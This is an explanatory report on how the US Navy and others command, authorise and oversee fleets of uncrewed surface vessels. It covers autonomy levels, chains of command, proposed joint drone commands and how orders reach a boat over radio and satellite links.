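# Human command and control of uncrewed surface vessel fleets

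## What is a fleet of robotic boats, and what does commanding one involve?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates on the water's surface with nobody aboard. USVs range from speedboats that may carry little besides an explosive charge to vessels the size of a patrol ship that can stay at sea for weeks. Many official documents use the older word "unmanned" instead of "uncrewed". The US Navy collectively calls its uncrewed air, surface and underwater craft robotic and autonomous systems (RAS).

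Navies want such vessels because they can cost less than crewed ships, since they need no living space, and because they suit missions too long or too dangerous for people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. Rebecca Gassler, who heads the US Navy's buying of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, compared USVs with the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), a written statement to the US Senate. That force consisted of the cruisers and destroyers that did the Navy's large-scale reconnaissance. Gassler and Trinque expect USVs to scout, screen, harass and wear down an enemy while crewed warships do the heaviest fighting, and they rule out an all-robotic navy. This mix of crewed and uncrewed ships is usually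 called a hybrid fleet.

An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to do a crew's work, such as keeping a lookout or repairing a fuel pump. Designing machinery to run longer without upkeep removes some of that work. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress barred the Navy from signing construction contracts for medium or large USVs unless the contracts require a demonstration in which the engines and electrical system run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. Software does some of the remaining work, and people elsewhere do the rest.

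### From attack boats to ocean-going vessels

There is no agreed classification of USVs. The US Navy sorts them by size. According to the Congressional Research Service, the practical difference is that crewed ships can carry and launch the smaller ones, while the larger ones sail directly from the pier.

The smaller boats are expendable attack craft, of which the best-known is Ukraine's Magura V5. According to *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones in international law, Ukraine reportedly used it in 2024 to sink a Russian corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. The first small USVs that the US Navy bought were also mostly for one-way attack, Gassler told senators at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). Ukraine's boats have since taken on roles beyond one-way attack. Media reports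 in 2025 credited a V5 with shooting down a helicopter, and the Miami Herald reported that another type, the Sea Baby, began as a cheap explosive boat and became a reusable one with rocket launchers.

Other small boats carry out surveillance or carry cargo. The Corsair, built by the American firm Saronic, is 24 feet long, can carry about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles and reaches more than 35 knots. gCaptain lists both surveillance and strikes among its uses. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025), describes two much slower boats. The Saildrone Voyager, driven mainly by wind, can monitor an area of sea for up to 100 days. The Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel, which the Marine Corps is developing, runs half-submerged to bring supplies to troops within an enemy's reach.

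Medium vessels are essentially ships without a crew. Sea Hunter and Seahawk, the US Navy's first, are about 41 metres long and displace 142 tonnes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025). They serve as distant sensors for crewed ships, mainly to hunt submarines. Both are based in San Diego and took part in a five-month deployment to the Indo-Pacific in 2024 with two larger prototypes, Ranger and Mariner. Those two are each about 59 metres (194 feet) long and displace about 673 tonnes, according to U.S. Navy figures.

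The Navy keeps changing its official labels for USVs. It planned separate medium and large programmes, merged them in 2025 into one called Modular Attack Surface Craft, then cancelled that in favour of a "medium" family whose vessels will carry their sensors or weapons in standard shipping containers. A medium USV may therefore be a radar picket one month and a supply ship the next, and the people directing it will have to know its current role.

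### "Uncrewed" does not mean "autonomous"

*From technology to law* distinguishes between "uncrewed" and "autonomous", which are often confused in everyday talk about drones. A vessel is uncrewed if nobody is on board, and autonomous if it makes its own operating decisions. An uncrewed boat may depend on a distant person for every turn of the rudder, and a ship that navigates itself may still carry sailors to operate its weapons. The Magura has "autonomous" in its full name, but the *Newport Manual*, a 2025 restatement of the law of naval warfare, describes the explosive boats that both sides have used in the Russia-Ukraine war as remotely controlled.

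With remote control, a person steers the boat over a radio or satellite link, usually by watching a camera picture, so the boat's performance is limited by both the link and the person. On a pre-programmed mission, the boat follows a stored list of positions and speeds without anyone steering it. It cannot respond to anything the planner did not foresee, so a fishing boat lying across the route is a serious problem.

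Under supervised autonomy, a person sets a goal and some limits, and software plots the course and avoids traffic, such as a fishing boat. The person watches and steps in when necessary. Engineers call this supervisory control, and most plans for large fleets are based on it. Under full autonomy, the software carries out the whole task after activation without supervision.

Real vessels rarely fit just one of these categories. The same boat might leave harbour under remote control, cross open water under supervision and then follow a pre-programmed search pattern. A boat may also be able to do one job autonomously but not another, so asking how autonomous it is is useful only if the job is specified. Before ordering medium USVs in September 2026, the Navy tested whether candidates could perceive the sea around them, follow the international rules for preventing collisions and complete a long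 mission, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). These tests covered seamanship, and a vessel could pass all of them without being able to tell a warship from a trawler, let alone having permission to fire on one.

### Command, control and the loop

Command is the legal authority to give orders to a force and the responsibility for what it does. Control is the practical means of directing a vessel and checking what it does: the console, the link, the software and the person at the screen. On a traditional warship, the captain holds command and the means of control are within a few steps of the bridge, so the distinction hardly matters.

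One person can command an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) while another operates it. The officer in command may never touch the controls, and the operator may have no authority to decide what the boat is for. In September 2023, for example, commercial operators launched Saildrone Voyagers from Key West, and company staff handled the boats for an operation of the US 4th Fleet.

*From technology to law* finds no treaty that defines "command", and none of the military and dictionary definitions it collects requires a commander to be in the same place as what they command. It concludes that an officer ashore can command an uncrewed boat, but that this does not make the boat a warship. Trinque told the senators that uncrewed vessels still depend on sailors, and that the Navy wants the benefits of local autonomy without giving up the accountability that goes with command at sea.

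Writers usually describe the level of human control over an action in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop (some writers say "off"), no one takes part in the action once the system is active.

People often apply these terms to a whole vessel, which causes confusion. They fit individual decisions much better, because one boat can be under all three arrangements in the same afternoon.

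### One patrol: directing, authorising and overseeing

People running a USV direct it (say what it is to do), authorise it (give permission for particular acts) and oversee it (check what it does and answer for the result). An unarmed surveillance patrol, now ordinary work for USVs, is a good example of all three. Voyagers gathered intelligence on drug smuggling in the Caribbean and the Pacific in early 2025. In spring 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that uncrewed speedboats were patrolling as part of operations against Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported that this was the first time Washington had acknowledged using such craft in an active conflict.

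Suppose a fleet commander wants to know which boats cross a certain strip of sea at night. Directing begins with turning that request into a task. The staff set the edges of the area, the dates, the kinds of vessel to report and the distance to keep from foreign coasts. A watch team then enters the task as positions and limits from an unmanned operations centre, a room ashore or on a ship where people direct and monitor uncrewed vessels. Nobody tells the boat how to handle each wave. A badly drawn boundary will do more harm than clumsy steering, because the boat will keep to it for weeks.

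Authorising starts when the commander approves the departure. On the fourth night, the camera picks up a fast boat without lights, heading out of the area. In this example, the standing orders reserve the decision to follow it for the watch officer, who has to weigh the gap this will leave in the search. She lets the USV follow and passes the boat's position to a coastguard cutter. The cutter's captain decides, under a separate authority, whether to stop and board the suspect boat. Had the USV been armed, using the weapon would have required a far more serious authorisation, and the United States has a specific policy on autonomous weapons.

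Commanding a USV involves overseeing it at every stage. The watch team checks its position, power and picture quality. As the USV follows its contact, a freighter approaches, and the software alters course to give way. The watch officer sees the turn begin and does not intervene, but she would have ordered the turn if the software had not started it. After the patrol, someone reviews the records to find out what the boat missed. The commander is responsible for the whole operation.

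The watch officer was in the loop for the decision to follow the fast boat and on the loop for the turn away from the freighter. If the satellite link had dropped for an hour around midnight, she would have been out of the loop for every manoeuvre in that hour, whatever the Navy's documents called the arrangement, because she could not have supervised a boat she could not see or reach.

### From four boats to hundreds

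One watch officer can easily supervise one boat, but the US Navy's fleet of small uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) grew from four to hundreds during 2025, Captain Garrett Miller told a conference in January 2026. Miller is commodore of Surface Development Group One, the command that brings USVs into the fleet. He said fully autonomous vessels call for a "completely different mindset", as Fletcher reported. At the same conference, Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander put the year-end count at close to 400, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*, and projected that about 500 small boats and 11 medium ones would follow.

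Alexander was counting inventory, which can include boats in storage that need nobody to direct them. The jump was also not part of a steady climb. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the April hearing, called the small-boat purchase a one-time buy forced on the Navy by a Pentagon initiative called Replicator, and complained that the Navy had then planned to cut the effort to nothing. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that decades of Navy research on such craft had "limited success" in becoming acquisition programmes.

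The medium vessels look like a firmer commitment. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program* reported that the Navy had picked seven designs for sea trials by May 2026. In September the Navy ordered 30 vessels from three firms, at an average of $40 million each, and the first should arrive before the end of fiscal 2027. Gassler had told the senators to expect roughly 70 in all, each with a planned life of five years. Miller expects the number in the Indo-Pacific to rise from about four to more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of small USVs (Stassis, 2026, *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*). Alexander projects that uncrewed vessels will make up about 45 per cent of the surface force in 2045.

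Regular service has barely begun. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported in late October that a medium USV was deploying "for the first time", even though four prototypes had spent five months in the Indo-Pacific in 2024. Presumably the earlier deployment was not counted because those vessels were still experimental, whereas Miller had promised that Seahawk and Sea Hunter would come under fleet control in 2026.

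Growth on this scale makes the old ratio of people to ships unworkable. If 400 small boats were at sea and each needed one person steering it around the clock, the fleet would need 1,200 operators a day in eight-hour watches, not counting cover for leave and sickness. It would also lose much of the saving that uncrewed boats are meant to bring. Galdorisi, in *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*, puts personnel at 70 per cent of a surface ship's lifetime cost, and moving the crew ashore would save only part of that. With one person for every ten boats, the 1,200 operators become 120. Experiments are needed to show whether one person can look after ten boats properly (researchers call the workable number "fan-out"), but every plan for a large fleet relies on some such ratio. The Navy has already moved away from pairing one crew with one ship. In mid-2025 two detachments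 ran five medium and large USVs between them, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Family of Unmanned Ships* (2025).

Directing, authorising and overseeing all change when a few people share many boats. People direct the boats by giving one task to a group and letting software divide it up; the Navy is already experimenting with small boats that coordinate their behaviour in this way. Requests for authorisation can pile up. If five boats each find a suspicious contact in the same ten minutes, the one officer with authority to approve a pursuit must take them in some order, or must have settled beforehand which pursuits need no approval. Overseeing suffers most, because nobody can watch 30 camera pictures at once. The watch team comes to rely on the software to flag what looks wrong, and may miss a fault that raises no alarm. A wrong setting copied to every boat in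 a squadron also endangers them all at once, whereas a tired helmsman endangers only one ship.

The Navy bought most of its small boats before it had decided how to use them. In January 2026 officials said they would finish the concepts of operations for small and medium USVs within several months. These documents set out what the vessels are for and how they will work with crewed ships. Galdorisi, a retired Navy captain, wrote in February that no such concept had yet appeared "in even the most basic form", and that Congress was right to be reluctant to pay for large numbers of vessels without one.

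## Who commands the boats?

Every US Navy vessel, crewed or not, belongs to two chains of command. Officers in the administrative chain find and train its people, keep it in repair and certify that it is ready. Officers in the operational chain decide where it goes and what it does there. On a destroyer, the two chains meet in the captain, who reports up both. An uncrewed boat has no captain aboard, so the chains have to meet somewhere else, and the Navy has not yet settled where.

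### Squadrons and divisions

The administrative side is the more settled of the two. Commander Jeremiah Daley began building the first unit, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One, in 2021, and the Navy commissioned it in May 2022 to experiment with USVs, according to the U.S. Navy's *USVDIV One Holds Change of Command Ceremony*. Commander Sophia Haberman relieved him in March 2024. Williams (2025), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One Holds Change of Command Ceremony*, reported that the unit had become Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One, at Port Hueneme, California, by the time she left in June 2025. Captain Garrett Miller presided at that handover as head of Surface Development Group One, which had begun as a squadron.

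Squadron One has medium vessels. Its Divisions 12 and 13 were training with the Sea Hunter type in San Diego Bay in May 2025, and Miller's group gave the squadron its tactics award for a second year running, according to the U.S. Navy's *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award*. Squadron Seven dates from April 2025, and the U.S. Navy's *USVRON 7 Established* describes it as working where bandwidth is scarce or completely denied by an enemy. Squadron Three, in San Diego, has Divisions 31, 32 and 33. A lieutenant took command of each division, according to *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31, 32, 33 Assume Command*, a notice from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

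A lieutenant is two grades below the commander who typically captains a destroyer. The destroyer captain commands one ship and its crew, while the lieutenant who heads a USV division commands a unit of people responsible for boats that have no commanding officers of their own. Naval aviation has long worked in a similar way, since a squadron has a commanding officer and its individual aircraft do not, but every crewed aircraft has a pilot in charge of it during flight.

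The squadrons come under a type commander, the Navy's term for an admiral responsible for the readiness of one kind of vessel across a whole fleet. For USVs in the Pacific, that is the commander of Naval Surface Force, US Pacific Fleet. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane held the post when he presided over the ceremonies for Squadron Seven and the three divisions. Destroyers and USVs in the Pacific therefore belong to the same organisation and compete for the same sailors and maintenance money.

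### Task forces

None of those officers would normally send a boat into the Strait of Hormuz. The authority to do so passes from the president and the defence secretary to a combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of all US forces in a region such as Europe or the Middle East. It then passes to the region's senior naval commander, to a numbered fleet and usually to a task force, which a fleet commander forms for a particular job.

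Several fleets have task forces that use uncrewed craft. Task Force 59, for example, belongs to the Fifth Fleet in the Middle East. A caption in Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026) describes a small reconnaissance boat operating in a Norwegian bay in May 2026, during the exercise Arctic Sentry, while "attached" to the commander of Task Force 66. In military usage, "attached" means that the boat has been temporarily placed under another commander.

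Authority over borrowed units comes in different levels. An officer with operational control can organise the units and give them missions. One with tactical control can direct their movements for a task but cannot reorganise them or give them a different purpose. A task force might hold operational control of ten boats and lend tactical control of two of them to a destroyer for a night. The boats' home squadron would remain responsible for the operators' qualifications and for overhauling the engines.

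In June 2026, two crewmen from an Army Apache helicopter came down in contested water in the Strait of Hormuz. Within two hours, Task Force 59 had sent out a Corsair, which found the men, and they climbed aboard (Wicker, 2026, *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*). Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, tells the story to support a reorganisation, so he does not say who gave which order. The quick dispatch suggests that the task force already had the boat in the area and the authority to send it. Having to send a request to a squadron in California and wait for a reply could have delayed the rescue.

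The division of labour is less clear for robotic boats than for ships. Suppose a squadron sends out a software update that changes how early its boats turn away from other traffic. Updating software is maintenance, which is an administrative responsibility, but this update also changes what ten boats in a Norwegian fjord will do tomorrow morning, which is the task force commander's responsibility. On a destroyer, the captain would hear of such a change and could refuse it until the patrol was over. With nobody aboard, someone has to specify in writing who has the authority to refuse it.

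### Sharing authority inside a strike group

One admiral commands a carrier strike group, which consists of an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escorting warships. No one person can fight off missiles, hunt submarines and plan air raids at the same time, so the admiral delegates authority by type of fighting. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations (the Navy's most senior officer), has listed the delegates as a strike commander, an air and missile defence commander, a sea combat commander (for enemy ships and submarines) and an information warfare commander.

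These warfare commanders work by what the Navy calls command by negation. Each acts on his or her own judgement, tells the admiral, and carries on unless the admiral says no. A person on the loop supervises a machine in the same way. The group also has coordinators, who allocate scarce resources such as helicopters among the warfare commanders but have no authority to use those resources to start a fight.

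In February 2026 Caudle said he was considering one more post, a robotic and autonomous systems commander. This officer would know how to control packages of uncrewed craft and would use them to achieve what the strike group's admiral wanted. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) quoted him as calling the post "almost a joint task force commander just for these systems alone". The Navy now assigns underwater drones to the submarine force, drone boats to the surface force and drone aircraft to the aviation force. Caudle sees this split as a problem because one kind of craft can seldom do a whole mission. He told reporters that the idea was about two weeks old, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its ‘unmanned dilemma’* (2026).

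Each existing warfare commander is responsible for a problem, whereas the new robotics officer would be responsible for a category of equipment that all the others want to use. For example, the sea combat commander may need a USV to tow a sonar array ahead of the carrier because of a possible submarine, while the strike commander would like to send the same boat 60 miles east with a radar reflector, to look like a bigger ship and draw enemy missiles. If the robotics officer commands the boat, both have to persuade someone who is responsible for neither the submarine nor the missiles. If the officer is a coordinator, the admiral's priorities determine where the boat goes, and the sea combat commander gives the orders once it gets there.

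Caudle's remarks support both options. A joint task force commander has forces and a mission, but Caudle also spoke of an officer on the strike group's staff who would help advise its commander. For a few boats working close to a carrier, a coordinator looks sufficient and would be less disruptive. A full commander makes more sense for a package of boats, aircraft and underwater craft operating hundreds of miles from any carrier, with no other warfare commander nearby. The choice was somewhat urgent because by April Caudle was saying that a medium USV would soon deploy with the Theodore Roosevelt's strike group.

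### What the Fighting Instructions leave open

The idea accompanied the *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions*, which Caudle issued on 9 February 2026 to guide how the service assembles and uses its forces. Its central proposal is that the Navy build "tailored forces" for particular regional problems instead of treating the carrier strike group as the answer to every request. "Tailored offsets", which are largely uncrewed systems, would strengthen these forces. Caudle dislikes the popular phrase "hybrid fleet". At the event recorded in CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), he said it made him picture a pie chart divided into crewed and uncrewed slices, whereas he wants robotic craft joined to crewed forces to solve specific problems.

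Caudle acknowledges in the document that the Navy must address "doctrinal shortfalls, organizational seams and process gaps" in how it commands those craft. The gaps include how to allocate robotic systems when deciding where to base forces, how widely to disperse them, and which combatant commander gets them. The last of these is "global force management", the Pentagon's procedure for sharing forces among commanders who all want more. The Navy has a standard model for familiar needs such as hunting submarines, but not for robotic systems.

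A regional commander who asks for a destroyer knows roughly what will arrive, but one who asks for twelve small boats might get only the hulls. To use them, the commander also needs operators, control stations, satellite capacity, spare parts, a ship or a beach to launch from, and a decision about whose orders the operators follow. Someone has to define this package before a commander can order it, which is the reason for the instruction, quoted by DefenseScoop, that robotic systems be "describable in standard terms, interfaces and outcomes".

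Certification is a related difficulty. A carrier strike group goes through a 36-month cycle that includes maintenance, training and a large final exercise in which assessors judge whether it is ready for major combat. Caudle told the CSIS audience that the organisations that certify strike groups do not cover the tailored forces, and that he would have to adjust the system. He named US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, as the probable test bed. That command has traditionally been a low priority for warships, so an unusual package of boats may be more attractive there than in the Pacific.

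Caudle says he has not published a separate strategy for uncrewed systems because he first needs to know what command structure would employ them. He described the Navy as being in a "discovery phase". This reverses the usual order, in which a strategy says what a force is for and the structure follows. His approach has some merit, because a strategy that could not name the officer in charge would be little more than a list of things to buy. But the boats were already arriving by the hundred, and until the Navy set out a strategy or a command structure, local commanders had to invent their own arrangements.

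An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) raised a broader objection to the title. "Fighting instructions" were historically the operational rules by which a fleet fought, while Caudle has called his document a strategy, a framework and a vision. He conceded the point in March, when he said it was really a strategic document. The objection has some force for USVs, because the document gives the Navy the task of working out who directs a drone boat in battle but does not answer the question itself.

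### The development centre

The Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, which will work out much of how the boats are commanded, opened on 24 September 2026 at Joint Expeditionary Base Little Creek-Fort Story in Virginia. Rear Admiral Melvin Smith is its first commander. The Navy already had such centres for aviation and for surface and mine warfare, which write tactics and train instructors to teach them. Caudle had said in April that he was thinking about one for robotics, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems*.

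The centre covers craft in the air, on the surface and under water. Its staff will run trials at sea against simulated threats and with degraded communications, and the Navy intends to retire systems that fail them. They will also draw up guidelines for how commanders plan missions and set operating limits for autonomous craft. Those limits matter most when an enemy has cut the boats off from their controllers. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Caudle's message to the fleet that "a prototype is not combat power". The message lists what a machine needs before it becomes useful, including authorities, command relationships, software and spare parts.

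Smith does not, however, command the boats. The centre reports to US Fleet Forces Command, the headquarters that prepares naval forces for deployment. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, it does not take over existing units or their responsibilities, so local experiments such as Task Force 59's may be able to continue. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center* reports that the type commanders also remain in place. Smith says his purpose is to give the Navy's autonomous efforts "a single home", but he will depend on other admirals to adopt the tactics he writes.

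Buying the craft is a separate job. In August 2026 the Navy created a single manager for robotic systems, with authority over requirements, budgets, technical standards and purchases. Christopher Miller (no connection with the captain in California) holds that post as well as the one for buying surface warships. He took over the work of an office that The Maritime Executive calls short-lived. In a classified report of March 2025, GAO had recommended reorganising the Navy's robotics work. More than a year later the Navy had not fully done so, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach*. The Navy has since reorganised, but it is unclear whether it will keep the new arrangement long enough to find out if it works.

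### A four-star command for every service's drones

Six days after the centre opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a much larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which would spread robotic systems throughout the armed forces under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some of the buying, training and career management that the Army, Navy and Air Force normally do. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that a year-long interim effort, Project Agincourt, would prepare for the command. The project's leaders are Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats for special forces.

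West and Strasiser set their timetable in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They gave themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers, and until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's legal powers. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin its basic work ("initial operational capability") by 1 October 2027.

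Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but the National Law Review says existing law lets the president establish one himself, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. It cites the return of US Space Command in 2019 as an example. It adds that the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. If the Review is right, Trump could create the headquarters without Congress but might struggle to give it the powers that were the reason for creating it. West and Strasiser seem to have prepared for this, since they wrote that Hegseth could delegate whatever authorities he already has.

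Funding is a more immediate problem. The start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still expects to reach the same defence total by other means.

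The Senate Armed Services Committee had acted first. Section 917 of its draft defence policy act for fiscal 2027, announced in June, provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). This too would have a four-star head, along with its own budget line, a component from each service, dedicated careers and authority to run operational tests. Its buying powers would be narrower than those Hegseth has in mind. The committee's summary describes the provision as "permitting" the command, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as a mandate.

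RASCOM is only a proposal in the Senate's version of the act. The House passed its own version in July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate fell short of the 60 votes it needed, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November. At the start of December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* pointed to discouraging signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon's plan has dates, but its funding is uncertain, as are the votes for the senators' text. The two proposals overlap so heavily that section 917, if it survives, would most likely be used as the legal basis for Hegseth's command.

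### By domain, by mission or under one roof

The Navy's present arrangement, by domain, has a solid advantage: the surface force already knows how to deal with corrosion and fouled propellers, and how to keep a boat out of the way of tankers. The Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for American air and space power, makes a parallel case for drone aircraft in the letter reported by AFA (2026). It argues that more is to be gained by developing them alongside other aircraft than alongside robotic trucks. One objection to organizing by domain is Caudle's point about incomplete missions. Another is that a community that has built its careers on destroyers may not fight hard for drone boats when money is short. Senator Scott's complaint that the Navy had planned to let its small-boat effort dwindle to nothing is at least consistent with that concern.

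Organising by mission puts all the craft used for one task, such as minehunting, under one officer, whether they work on the surface, underwater or in the air. The Royal Navy has gone furthest with this in mine clearance. Its Mine and Threat Exploitation Group has operated crewed minehunters together with uncrewed boats that tow sonar or sweeping gear. In 2023 Britain bought a commercial vessel, now named Stirling Castle, as a floating base for the uncrewed boats. The people who direct these boats are therefore mainly mine warfare specialists, and the officer who decides what to do about a doubtful object on sonar has done the same job from a crewed ship.

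Organising command by mission suits mine clearance unusually well, because the work is slow, specialised and much the same from one sea to the next. It suits the US Navy's new medium vessels less well, because a vessel that swapped one container of equipment for another would also change commanders and get new operators who had never handled that hull. Mission organisation works better as a temporary arrangement at sea, which is roughly what a task force is. Wicker objects that service in a unit like Task Force 59 counts as a temporary assignment, so people acquire a rare skill and then move on to something unrelated.

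His remedy is the joint command, and the strongest evidence for it is the Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which gave the Navy its sudden abundance of small boats. A Senate staff member told reporters that Replicator bought craft without settling who would train units to use them and deliver those units to regional commanders (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). The staff's plan is to centralise that work temporarily, then return it to the services. Another argument for a joint command is that uncrewed boats no longer belong to the Navy alone. The Marine Corps is developing a cargo craft, and the US Army wants autonomous watercraft for resupply in service by fiscal 2028. Without a common authority, the three services could easily end up with boats in the same strait that cannot exchange position reports.

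The Air & Space Forces Association objects that a command built around one kind of technology would conflict with the way wars are fought. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at its research institute, fears that the craft would be "separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". As a claim about who gives orders in battle, this overlooks the Senate's text, which provides for operational employment "through other combatant commands". Wicker also says that RASCOM is not meant to be a standalone fighting force. Task Force 66 would still assign tasks to a boat in Norway.

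Deptula's worry applies better to the supply side. Modern boats depend on software and data that a central headquarters could come to control, and a commander who has to ask Washington to change the target library has lost some control over the boats, whatever the organisation chart shows. West and Strasiser appear to see the danger, though new headquarters usually promise not to overreach. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported that their October letter promised to let each theatre build its own mix of systems and said they would not "replace one bureaucracy with another".

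Ukraine has tried several command arrangements at once. Its domestic security service, the SBU, runs the Sea Baby boats, and its military intelligence directorate runs the Maguras through a special unit called Group 13. The navy formed its own drone-boat brigade, the 385th, in 2023. In 2024 Ukraine went further than either American proposal and created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces for drones of every kind, but the SBU and the military intelligence directorate kept their boats.

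Ukraine's boats have done more damage to an enemy fleet than anyone else's, even though staff colleges would expect this command arrangement to work badly. Small teams worked directly with the boats' builders and could change a design between raids. They also had an easier command problem than the US Navy has. Ukraine had scuttled its flagship in the first days of the invasion and had almost no large warships for the boats to work with, so nobody needed to fit them into a strike group or share them among four warfare commanders. The raids took place in one sea, against one enemy, at ranges the boats could cover from home.

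An American boat may train in California, patrol off Norway under one admiral and go to the Gulf under another. This is a reason to leave training and repair with the surface force, which has the sailors, and to give task forces control at sea. A joint body would only set common standards and make the purchases that no single service will make. Section 917 comes fairly close to this arrangement if its drafters keep their promise to hand force generation back. AutoWarCom could also come close, but "service-like authorities" could cover many different powers, and Congress has not yet agreed to any of them.

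## How does an order reach a boat, and what happens when the link fails?

An order to a USV passes through several people, at least two computers and a radio or satellite link before the boat's rudder moves. On a destroyer, the helmsman repeats the captain's order and turns the wheel, and each can tell at once if the other has misunderstood. A watch team hundreds of miles from its boat has to build a similar check into every stage and plan for the link failing mid-task.

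### From the commander's intent to the rudder

During BALTOPS, a NATO exercise in the Baltic in June 2026, sailors of the US Navy's Division 32 played the enemy, sending small boats at allied warships so that the crews could practise defending themselves (Keenan, *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*, 2026). The boats, called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), look like speedboats without seats. An officer in charge of an attack might want two GARCs to approach a frigate from its starboard side at 2 p.m.

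The order starts as the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and limits that lets subordinates adapt when details of the plan go wrong. Here the intent might be to give the frigate's lookouts a realistic approach to spot without ever coming within 300 metres of any ship. The officer can change or cancel the attack until the boats are out of reach. The record at this stage is the written order, with a name and time on it.

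The division's planners then turn the intent into a mission plan that a computer can use. It contains start positions, a route, speeds, a 300-metre circle that moves with the frigate, a finishing time and instructions for a loss of contact. The division's commanding officer can approve the plan or send it back. The plan file is the record, and it needs a version number because an operator who loads the previous day's file will send the boats towards the frigate's old position.

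Civilian shipping now has a standard for this step. Under the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted in May 2026, a navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the ship's master has checked and approved it. The code covers cargo ships, not warships, and is voluntary for now. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) forecasts that a mandatory version will enter into force in 2032.

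In the operations centre, the watch team checks the boats, loads the plan and starts it. Standing orders determine how much an operator may then change. In *Paving the Way for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Laird, 2021), Jack Rowley, a former surface warfare officer who works for a maker of USVs, said that operators should be able to reprogram a boat or a whole group when its camera or radar shows the need. They would pass what they saw to the ship's tactical action officer, who directs its fighting, or to the watch officer in its combat information centre. This would give operators fairly wide discretion. In the mock attack, an operator who sees a yacht crossing should be free to stop both boats without asking, but picking a different frigate is a decision for the watch officer. The team keeps a written log of who ordered what and why, and no software can reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

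The control software converts the path the operator draws on a chart into messages for each boat. It can reject a path that breaks a limit, so the standing orders have to name the person who may override it. It also keeps its own time-stamped log of commands and the accounts that issued them. The messages go by radio if the boat is close and by satellite if it is not. A commercial satellite network is outside the watch's control, and its owner can end the mission by switching it off. An order that the team has sent may never have arrived, so the important record is the boat's acknowledgement.

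The boat's planner compares the path with what its radar and cameras detect and works out headings and speeds. It will turn away from a ferry without an operator's approval. It should be able to change the route within its limits but unable to change the task. The IMO wants the override on a civilian ship to be simple to use, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. It also wants ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

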